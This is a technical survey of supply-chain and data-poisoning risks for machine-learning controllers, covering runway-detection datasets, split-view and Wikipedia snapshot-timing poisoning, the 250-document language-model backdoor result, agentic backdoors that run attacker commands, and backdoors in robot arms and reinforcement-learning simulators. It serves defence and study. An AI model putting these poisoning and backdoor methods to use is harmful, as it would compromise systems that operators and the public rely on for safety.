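# Supply-Chain and Dataset-Access Risks for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems, and What Provenance Checks Can Do About Them

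## How a learned controller is built and who can interfere with it

A learned controller is a trained machine-learning model whose outputs move a physical system. It can do this directly, as when a neural network sets the torques in a robot's joints, or through a control loop, as when a network estimates an aircraft's position and an autopilot uses the estimate to steer. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. They gather example inputs with their correct answers, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs come close to those answers.

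Few developers make every part of a learned controller themselves. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, observe that most organisations find it too hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they rely on public or commercial datasets. Many also start from a model that someone else has trained, and train it further with third-party software packages. Each supplier, and anyone who breaks into a supplier's systems, gains some influence over how the finished controller behaves. How much influence depends on whether they can read the data, change the data or the weights, or run code on the computers used to train the model.

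### A camera that finds the runway

Aircraft can already land themselves at airports with the right radio equipment on the ground. Airbus (2026) is working on a system that would not need that equipment. Onboard cameras film the approach and a model locates the runway in the images, giving the pilots or the aircraft an independent source of position. The company describes the work as research, far from commercial certification.

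*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps for computing an aircraft's position from an image. A detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second stage finds features inside the crop, typically the runway's four corners. A geometric calculation then matches the corners to their real positions on the ground to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. The detector is part of a learned controller if this result goes to the autopilot rather than only to a display, where a pilot decides how to act on it.

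An error in the predicted box around the runway carries through to the position estimate, and ordinary accuracy scores can miss such errors. The two detectors that Zouzou and colleagues built scored about 97 and 98 out of 100 on the standard measure, which rewards overlap between the predicted box and the true one. When a detection counted only if the box held the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.77 and 1.31. Widening the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels a side raised them to between 53 and 57. An attacker might therefore be able to spoil the position estimate by making the box a few pixels off, without hiding the runway from the detector, and the standard score would barely change.

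### From raw images to an installed model

**Collection.** *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), by a team with Airbus members, describes data collection and labelling as too costly for a single company or product. The team photographed airports across the United States from a camera-equipped aircraft, but many of the images looked alike, so they combined 1,000 real images with 10,000 from the commercial flight simulator X-Plane 12. Average precision on real daytime photographs rose from 58.6 to about 65. Adding simulated night scenes raised average precision on real night photographs from 15.2 to 43.4. A cautious manufacturer that excluded outside material would lose these gains.

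The public alternative is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues built the first version (*LARD*, 2023) from Google Earth Studio renderings and hand-labelled frames from online landing videos. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which holds around 110,000 images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The makers of this version work at Airbus, Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the French defence procurement agency and a research institute in Toulouse. They state an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work. Its limits include clear weather and an aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline.

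**Labelling.** A label in this dataset is the runway's position in the image. Software computes it from the camera's position and the coordinates of the runway's corners, which originally come from OurAirports, an open database. Bougacha and colleagues found that its entries were typically a few metres off, enough to make a label useless. To correct the coordinates, they pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway end, discarded the bad views by hand, and used a separate detector, trained on 500 hand-labelled images, to locate the painted threshold stripes. One learned model therefore helps produce the labels used to train the next. Chigot and colleagues label real photographs automatically from GPS positions, and warn that miscalibration or cloud can make those labels wrong.

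The scenarios for LARD 2.0 called for roughly 30,000 images from each of the five sources. Quality control rejected about a quarter, for example because the virtual camera was inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing from the satellite picture. Whoever writes the rejection rules decides which images are kept out of training. Hosting companies then distribute the finished dataset. DEEL-AI's *LARD_V2* is the makers' copy on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets, which also lists a duplicate of DEEL-AI's files under a different account. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the duplicate, but two downloads of "LARD" can come from different parties.

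**Choice of a pretrained model.** A pretrained model, or base model, is one that someone else has trained and that a developer downloads and adapts. For runway work, it is often a member of the YOLO family of fast object detectors, which commonly come with weights trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Zouzou and colleagues took their starting weights from the official YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 repositories. A developer may also download a model without meaning to, since the popular Ultralytics package downloads its models automatically on first use, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

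In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained a runway detector for Airbus on 6,730 proprietary images from 95 airports. They started every version from public COCO weights and built the detector with an open-source library, SuperGradients. Keeping the images in-house would not protect the detector from tampering with those weights or that library.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of the base model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Zouzou and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on 11,546 synthetic LARD images, making 100 passes through the set. The outside parties at this stage are the people who write the training framework and its dependencies, plus the cloud provider if the developer rents the machines.

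**Conversion for the target hardware.** An aircraft's computer has far less power than the machines that train the model, so engineers shrink the model to fit. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight with less precision, such as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Smith and Ingram list the conversion as a separate attack surface, citing research on object detectors in which the rounding triggers hidden behaviour. A developer who tests only the full-precision model has not tested the version that runs on the aircraft. The conversion tools also usually come from outside, often from the chip's maker.

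**Installation.** Finally, the model becomes part of a system that includes cameras, data storage and flight software. A program called a runtime, usually made by another supplier, executes the model on the device. Integrators and maintenance staff also handle the files, and later updates go through the same process.

### How much software that involves

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure the code behind these steps. They picked 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for every job from collecting data to serving a finished model, and traced their dependencies. The projects declare 4,664 packages, whose own dependencies lead to 11,508 indirect packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The indirect packages, which the projects' developers did not choose directly, contain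 another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

The 48 projects form a general stack, including tools for language models and online services that no landing system needs, so a team training a small runway detector would pull in much less code. Cesarano and Monperrus also left out of their count the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components and any dependencies that appear only at run time, such as graphics drivers. The proportion probably carries over, with most of the code arriving because some other package needs it.

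Airbus wants its engineers to keep "absolute visibility over all software lines of code" in embedded AI. That is demanding but imaginable for the software on board. However, the weights on board come from training software that is not itself on the aircraft.

### Reading, changing and running code

Anyone can download the LARD dataset, but only people with write access to its makers' accounts can change the official copy. At every supplier, some people can only read the material while others can change it, and the harm they could do differs accordingly.

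Read-only access to the training data threatens confidentiality but doesn't let an intruder alter the model. The images may be trade secrets (Fritsch and colleagues used only part of Airbus's collection, for confidentiality reasons), and the data may also reveal where the model is weak. For instance, an intruder could count the scenes in Fritsch and colleagues' training set and find that few are at night. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also distinguishes theft from tampering for cars. It lists phishing, insiders and compromised storage as routes to stealing data. Its routes to corrupting data include false labels and an intruder's control of the pipeline while the vehicle's data is on its way to storage.

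Someone with write access to the training data or the model file can change how the model behaves. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching poisoning that makes the model worse overall. A backdoor is harder to catch because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known illustration from 2017, in which a model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Someone who can edit the weights can put the behaviour directly into the model file without using poisoned examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, calls this model poisoning.

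An attacker who can run code in the development environment has the widest of these powers. Code inside a training job has the job's permissions, so it can normally read the dataset, alter examples on their way into training, and overwrite the finished weights. It can also steal passwords and keys to other systems. The code might arrive in a software package or in a model file, since some file formats can carry instructions that run when a developer loads the model. The attack can leave the published dataset unchanged, in which case a later check of that dataset would not detect it.

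### Why nobody can read the weights

A customer who distrusts a piece of ordinary software can have it checked in two ways if the source code is available. A reviewer can search the source for harmful code, and an independent party can recompile it and compare the result with the program the supplier shipped. If the build process is reproducible, any difference points to tampering.

Trained weights can't be verified by reading them or by rebuilding them. The smallest model that Fritsch and colleagues trained has 9.89 million parameters, none of which means anything on its own. A programmer who wanted a detector to fail when it saw a certain marking would have to write that condition in the code, where a reviewer could find it, but in a trained network the condition can be spread across many parameters. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore distinguish artefacts such as training scripts, whose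 behaviour people can work out by inspecting them or regenerating them from source, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour inspection alone doesn't reveal. Rebuilding the model doesn't help either, because two runs of the same training procedure end in different weights. The model can still be tested, but a backdoored model behaves normally on every input that lacks the trigger.

Because the contents are so hard to judge, much of the defence relies on checking the file and its history. A file has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. This is usually checked with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes and that nobody can feasibly forge. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for that file. Provenance is the broader record of where an artefact came from, who made it, and what inputs and steps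 were used.

A dataset can match its official hash and still contain wrong labels. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If somebody had shifted a runway's corners in OurAirports and the correction step had missed it, LARD would have been published with wrong labels for that runway, and every download would still match the official hash. To find the fault, an auditor would need a record that goes back past the hub and the image generators to the runway coordinates.

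## How poisoned examples get into a training set, and how few are needed

If a wrong runway coordinate can reach a published dataset by accident, somebody could put one there on purpose. How much this should worry a manufacturer depends on how easily outsiders can get examples into a training set and how many they need. Getting them in has turned out to be easier, and the number needed smaller, than researchers used to assume, although the lowest counts come from attacks much simpler than making a vehicle steer wrong.

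### The attacker's problem

Call the clean training data D and the poisoned examples P. Training on the two together produces a model M(D ∪ P), and the attacker looks for the P that achieves

$$\max_{|P| \le n} \; G\big(M(D \cup P)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad A\big(M(D \cup P)\big) \ge A\big(M(D)\big) - \varepsilon$$

G is the rate at which the model does what the attacker wants, A is its accuracy on clean test data, n is the number of examples the attacker can place, and ε is a drop in accuracy too small for the developer to notice. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, those examples move from D to P. The accuracy condition is needed because a developer would discard a visibly worse model.

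Solving this exactly would take a great deal of computation, since scoring each candidate P means training another model. In most experiments, researchers skip the search, pick a simple kind of poison, and vary the amount to see when the behaviour appears.

In label flipping, the simplest kind of poisoning, the attacker changes only the input's label, so a recording of a truck enters training marked "car". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to lower a model's overall quality, but an attacker who flips labels in only one class can make the model fail mostly on that class. In trigger insertion, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern to the input and changing its label.

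A careful reviewer could catch both by looking at the examples, because the labels are wrong. Clean-label poisoning is designed to pass that review. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term only for poisoned examples whose labels a human checker would judge correct. The attacker changes the input instead of the label, typically too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change what the model learns from it.

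### Datasets published as lists of links

Many of the largest image datasets consist of links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, lists five billion web addresses with a caption for each. The maintainers don't host the pictures because they would fill several hundred terabytes and because of copyright and privacy concerns. Anyone training on the dataset uses a tool to download each picture from its original website.

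The website may no longer hold the picture that the curator saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this mismatch split-view poisoning. The cheapest way to do it is to buy expired domains. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. The buyer can't edit the captions or add links to the list, but does control every image the list links to on that domain.

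In the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were hosted on expired domains, and the oldest datasets were generally the worst affected. Not all of those domains were for sale, but at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. New datasets can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

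The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the expired domains. To see whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request, and studied the logs. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker's target in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images needed captions that suited the attack, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains hosting them. The widely cited $60 figure is the price of controlling a quantity of images whose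 captions may not suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues' other attack doesn't require buying anything. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, and developers usually take the text from the official snapshots, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could make the edit just before then, and the snapshot would keep it permanently even after volunteers reverted it.

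The researchers estimated from past edit records that such edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the other language editions. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and account bans to stop anyone from reaching these totals.

None of the ten datasets is for flying or driving, and LARD is a finished set of image files, so buying an expired domain would not alter it. A manufacturer is more likely to inherit this kind of poison through a base model trained on web images. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that contamination in a shared dataset or pretrained model can spread to every system built on it. Besides Wikipedia, the timing trick could work on any openly editable database that a dataset maker copies on a predictable date.

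The link-list attack is easy to detect in principle. If the maintainer publishes a hash of every image, the download tool can reject a swapped one. Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but nearly all of their download tools ignored them. The maintainers of six more added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

### Comment sections, contractors, fleets and insiders

Strangers can also add text to some web pages by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a language model's training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of the pages, then ran the copies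 through standard extraction and filtering software. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of the extracted comments passed the filters.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of all pages. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents through, but would post only about 6,300 comments because most pages have no comment section. Adverts also place a stranger's words on other people's pages, but they turned out not to work for this because the extracted text leaves them out.

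Sensor data for vehicles and robots passes through shared hubs. On a hub that accepts uploads from anyone, an attacker can publish a new dataset under a plausible name or a modified copy of a respected one. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, but the attack works only if a developer chooses the attacker's dataset.

Labelling contractors already have the access an attacker would want. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a dataset's labels depend on who the annotators are, what instructions they follow and how the project settles disagreements. An annotator who deliberately mislabels one rare kind of object may just look careless. If several annotators label each image, the others will usually outvote a lone attacker, but voting won't stop an attacker who writes the instructions or settles the disputes. It is unclear how practical this route is, and researchers have studied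 it less than poisoning through the public web.

Developers also record a deployed system's inputs, its actions and how people responded, then use some of those records for further training. With a fleet of vehicles, a person with no access to the company's computers could influence its data by arranging what the cameras record. A fleet collects far more than anyone can label, so most recordings will never reach training, and an attacker would have to stage scenes that the selection software would pick. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this feedback loop but do not describe an attack on it.

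Poisoning a training set is easiest for an insider. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) rates how exposed each stage of a typical training pipeline is when nobody signs the files, and finds that the table of labels is one of the weakest points for label flipping. Changing an entry takes seconds and leaves the recordings untouched, so a check of only the recordings would miss the change.

### The 250-document experiment

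Until recently, researchers mostly described the amount of data an attacker controls as a percentage of the training set, typically 0.1%, whatever the size of the model. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The largest model therefore received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

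The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and write normally otherwise. They chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it straight after the initial training, without fine-tuning. For the two smallest model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

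The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

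Smaller follow-up experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

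### Why a fixed count matters

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for both the smallest and the largest model in the experiment, adding clean data achieves very little, and a larger collection gives the attacker more places to hide them. Adding clean data would be a defence if poisoning instead took a fixed share of the training text. At a share of 0.1%, and using the experiment's average document length, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

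The same reasoning applies to a buyer's acceptance rule. A limit of 0.01% bad examples permits 100 in a dataset of one million and 10,000 in a dataset of 100 million. It would make more sense to limit the number of bad examples rather than the percentage, though a small number is harder to check by random sampling.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size also behaved alike when trained on different amounts of clean data. Another plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the response. However, the backdoor did slowly weaken when the team continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone.

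The poisoned percentage still matters when an attacker wants to damage a language model generally instead of planting a hidden behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. This fits the explanation above, because an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data, whereas a backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on inputs that the clean data doesn't cover.

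### How far the number carries

According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report used this result to question the idea that bigger datasets dilute poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the finding but argues that it doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, which is a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish, in a much larger model. Souly and colleagues had already left open whether harder behaviours need more poison, and whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

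Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run an attacker's command when its input contained a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any of the three sizes.

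The attack did work with much more poison. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text (on the order of 500,000 rather short documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The single-try rate was about 51%. The trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in normal use; when it was a rare string of characters instead, the 32-try figure was only 10.5%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

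The results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data determines success for this harder behaviour. With the rare string as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, middle and large models. Each rate comes from a single training run, and the rates look too erratic to support any rule.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes an agent take a hidden extra action. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. The threshold was higher, though, as no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models began misbehaving without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. *Trained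 to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, treats poisoned fine-tuning datasets as a way to run malicious code on a user's machine.

Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose steeply with model size. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. However, the two teams planted different things. Graf and colleagues tried to shift a model's general preference between two companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, without using a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may well disturb a general preference more than a response to one specific cue, but nobody has compared the two directly.

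All of these are language models with at least tens of millions of parameters, and mostly far more. A runway detector may have around ten million and learns from labelled images, so the number 250 shouldn't go into its safety case. The warning against relying on a small percentage probably does carry over.

### Forty-eight mislabelled trucks

Dahme's experiment uses data closer to what sensors on a vehicle or at a road junction would record. The data comes from MELAUDIS, a public collection of about 9,600 sound clips of single vehicles passing microphones at intersections in Melbourne. A small neural network learns to sort the clips into six classes using spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. Cars make up 84% of the clips and trucks only 2.7%.

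Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips (0.5% of the dataset) as cars and trained the network three times. On average, the poisoned networks classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the poisoning.

The arithmetic explains how overall accuracy can hide such a failure. It is an average over all test examples, so a class that supplies a fraction β of them can lower it by at most β, even if the model gets every one wrong:

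$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc} \le \beta$$

For trucks the limit is 2.7 percentage points, and a developer could easily attribute a drop of that size to an unlucky training run. The rule holds for any classifier and any cause of failure. For example, a runway detector might be tested on equal numbers of images from 95 airports, the number in the Airbus collection that Fritsch and colleagues used. If it missed every runway at one airport, its overall detection rate would fall by about one percentage point.

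The measured results of the attack are less convincing than the arithmetic. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half points, yet accuracy didn't change. Either improvement in the other classes happened to offset the loss, or the clean network was already poor at recognising trucks. Dahme reports that the clean network called almost none of them cars, but doesn't report how many it classified correctly. It can't have been a strong classifier, since always answering "car" would score 84%.

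Although the attack poisoned 0.5% of the training set, it mislabelled roughly a quarter of the truck clips, because there were only about 182 of them. Dahme acknowledges that the small class partly explains the high success rate. The most heavily poisoned condition reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained, so something in that account is wrong.

Dahme also tried adding a trigger, a small bright square in the corner of each poisoned spectrogram. The network misclassified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the square. Dahme's explanation is that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn the class. An attacker targeting a rare class might therefore not need a trigger.

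Reporting accuracy separately for each class would have exposed the mislabelled trucks immediately, with almost no extra work. But the classes have to separate out the dangerous cases. A table with one row for "pedestrian" could still hide a failure on pedestrians at night, and it wouldn't reveal a working backdoor.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran on their own copies of the data. Carlini and colleagues did look for a real attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They compared the original data with downloads they had made by 2022. In one dataset of about three million images, only one domain with more than ten images matched. A speculator had bought it and was answering every request with an advert. They found no match in LAION-400M.

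That search could easily have missed something. By their measure, more than 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed since its release, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved. The search also doesn't cover the years since it was done.

Harmful material has entered web datasets without the maintainers noticing. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, after developers had already trained image generators on the dataset. Careless collection is enough to explain that case, but if illegal images could stay in the dataset for so long, a few hundred subtly altered ones could easily have gone unnoticed too.

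TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a campaign to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. Such a campaign needs publicity, but someone planting a backdoor in a vehicle's perception system would want to keep it secret, and if the attack worked, the developer's ordinary tests would still pass. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

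## Backdoors in controllers, from poisoned demonstrations and from downloaded models

When Dahme's poisoned network misclassified a truck, the error did not affect the next recording. But a learned controller runs in a loop. Its output moves the machine, the movement changes what the camera records, and the model computes its next output from the new image. An attacker can use this loop to turn a small error into a large one, or to steer the machine through a whole task. The trigger can be an ordinary object that somebody leaves in the camera's view.

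### What the loop changes

Suppose a car travels at speed v and a backdoor adds a constant error ω to its rate of turn. After t seconds, the car has drifted sideways by about

$$y(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, t^2$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a steering error that turns the car off course by half a degree per second moves it 9 centimetres sideways in the first second and 2.2 metres in five seconds, which is enough to leave most lanes. A sound controller would correct the drift from the next few images, but a backdoored one can keep adding the error for as long as the trigger is present.

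*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a simple backdoor in which a small second network runs beside a wheeled robot's controller and multiplies both wheel speeds by a number that depends on the trigger. Since both wheels get the same factor, the robot at first stays on the same curve but travels along it too fast, too slowly or not at all. An inspector who compared the model's structure with its documentation would find the extra network. Most other backdoors change only the values of existing weights, so this comparison would not reveal them.

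*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feedback loop can also work against the attacker, because in long robot tasks it can dilute or cancel a trigger's effect. This matters less to an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, since one bad movement at the wrong moment may be enough. To make the robot carry out a different task, the attacker has to keep control through every step. If a task has five steps and the attack gets through each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time.

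### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs movements. For a typical arm, each output is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. Developers train these models on demonstrations, which are recordings of the arm doing the task correctly, often with a person guiding it. To poison a demonstration, an attacker adds the trigger to the scene and replaces the recorded movements with different ones.

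In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared existing attacks on three such models and added a backdoor of their own. Earlier backdoors had mostly made the robot fail or freeze, but theirs was meant to make it perform a particular sequence of actions, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere the user hadn't asked for. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations with a trigger that combined a popcorn container in view and the word "magic" in the instruction.

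In simulation on the LIBERO manipulation benchmarks, the arm performed the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of triggered trials on average. The rate was 81.5% on the benchmark that varies the objects, but only 28% on LIBERO-10, which has more diverse tasks and few demonstrations of each. Li and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical Franka arm, with a blue cube in place of the popcorn container. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials, and the arm completed 60% of its normal tasks when the trigger was absent.

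In simulation, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with the phrase alone and 46.2% with the object alone. An attacker who can leave a cube on a workbench but can't change the robot's instructions would be limited to the lower rate.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations and left the instructions unchanged. They wanted the arm to ignore its instruction whenever the trigger object was in view and put that object on a plate instead. With the OpenVLA-OFT model on the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark, again in simulation, the arm did this in 86.4% of 500 triggered episodes. In 500 episodes without the trigger, it completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, compared with a published score of 97.6% for an unpoisoned model. The average success rate across four models and four benchmarks was 78.2%.

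The 1% figure comes from an attack that involves much more than adding a few recordings to a dataset. Huang and colleagues used a copy of the model to adjust the trigger object's texture, size and position so that it would have a stronger effect. They also ran the fine-tuning themselves, training separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, then merging everything into one model. Only somebody who supplies the finished model could do all of that. When they tested two earlier attacks that only mix poisoned demonstrations into the training data, the success rates at the same 1% were 7.6% for GoBA and 14.8% for Li and colleagues' attack.

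A person who only contributes demonstrations might still do better than those two figures if they knew which public model the developer would start from, because they could design the trigger object in advance. Huang and colleagues achieved a 68.8% success rate with the optimised object but a single shared set of added weights, although they still controlled the training in that experiment.

GoBA rarely got the arm to finish the attacker's task, but the arm failed at its own task in 93.6% of triggered episodes, compared with 5.6% for an unpoisoned model with the same object in view. Huang and colleagues found that the arm nearly always reached for the trigger object and went wrong later. With GoBA, about half of all episodes failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Near people, an arm that lifts the wrong object and then loses control of it could be as dangerous as one that completes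 the attacker's task.

Huang and colleagues' results on a physical arm were weaker. They trained a model on four tasks, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. In 80 trials with the trigger present, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times (57.5%) and failed at its own task 72 times. Without the trigger, it completed 48 of 80 normal tasks, compared with 50 for an unpoisoned model.

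The trigger can look ordinary. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses features that belong in the scene, such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a plaid shirt. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in the robot's starting pose, so a guard watching the camera feed would see no added object.

### Training in someone else's simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. An attacker could tamper with the rewards, the states (the simulated sensor readings the agent receives), or how the simulator responds to actions.

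Earlier backdoors relied on changing the rewards. The attacker added a trigger to some states and raised the reward for the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger was present. This takes deep access, in some cases malware that can read and write the training computer's memory. A malicious simulator often could not change the reward, because in many projects the developer's own code calculates it outside the simulator.

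*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor without changing or even reading the rewards. The tampered simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state. If the agent then takes any action other than the one the attacker chose, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Otherwise, training continues as normal.

This works because acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The best available action can't be worse than the average of all of them, so there is always some action a with

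$$Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{uniform}}\big[\,Q(s,a')\,\big]$$

A spell of random actions lowers the agent's reward unless every action is equally good, so the agent learns to avoid it by taking the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't need to know what the task is. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never the best strategy, an optimal agent in the tampered simulator always responds to the trigger and is also optimal at the real task. More thorough training should therefore make the backdoor more reliable.

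The researchers tested the attack on three standard simulated control tasks, with the trigger in 1% of the time steps. The agents took the attacker's action in 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered states. Their normal scores ranged from 6% worse to 11% better than those of unpoisoned agents. Two reward-tampering attacks that the researchers adapted to the same tasks had success rates of only 0% to 65.5%. The trigger in these tests was an artificial flag added to the sensor readings, which nobody could place in the real world.

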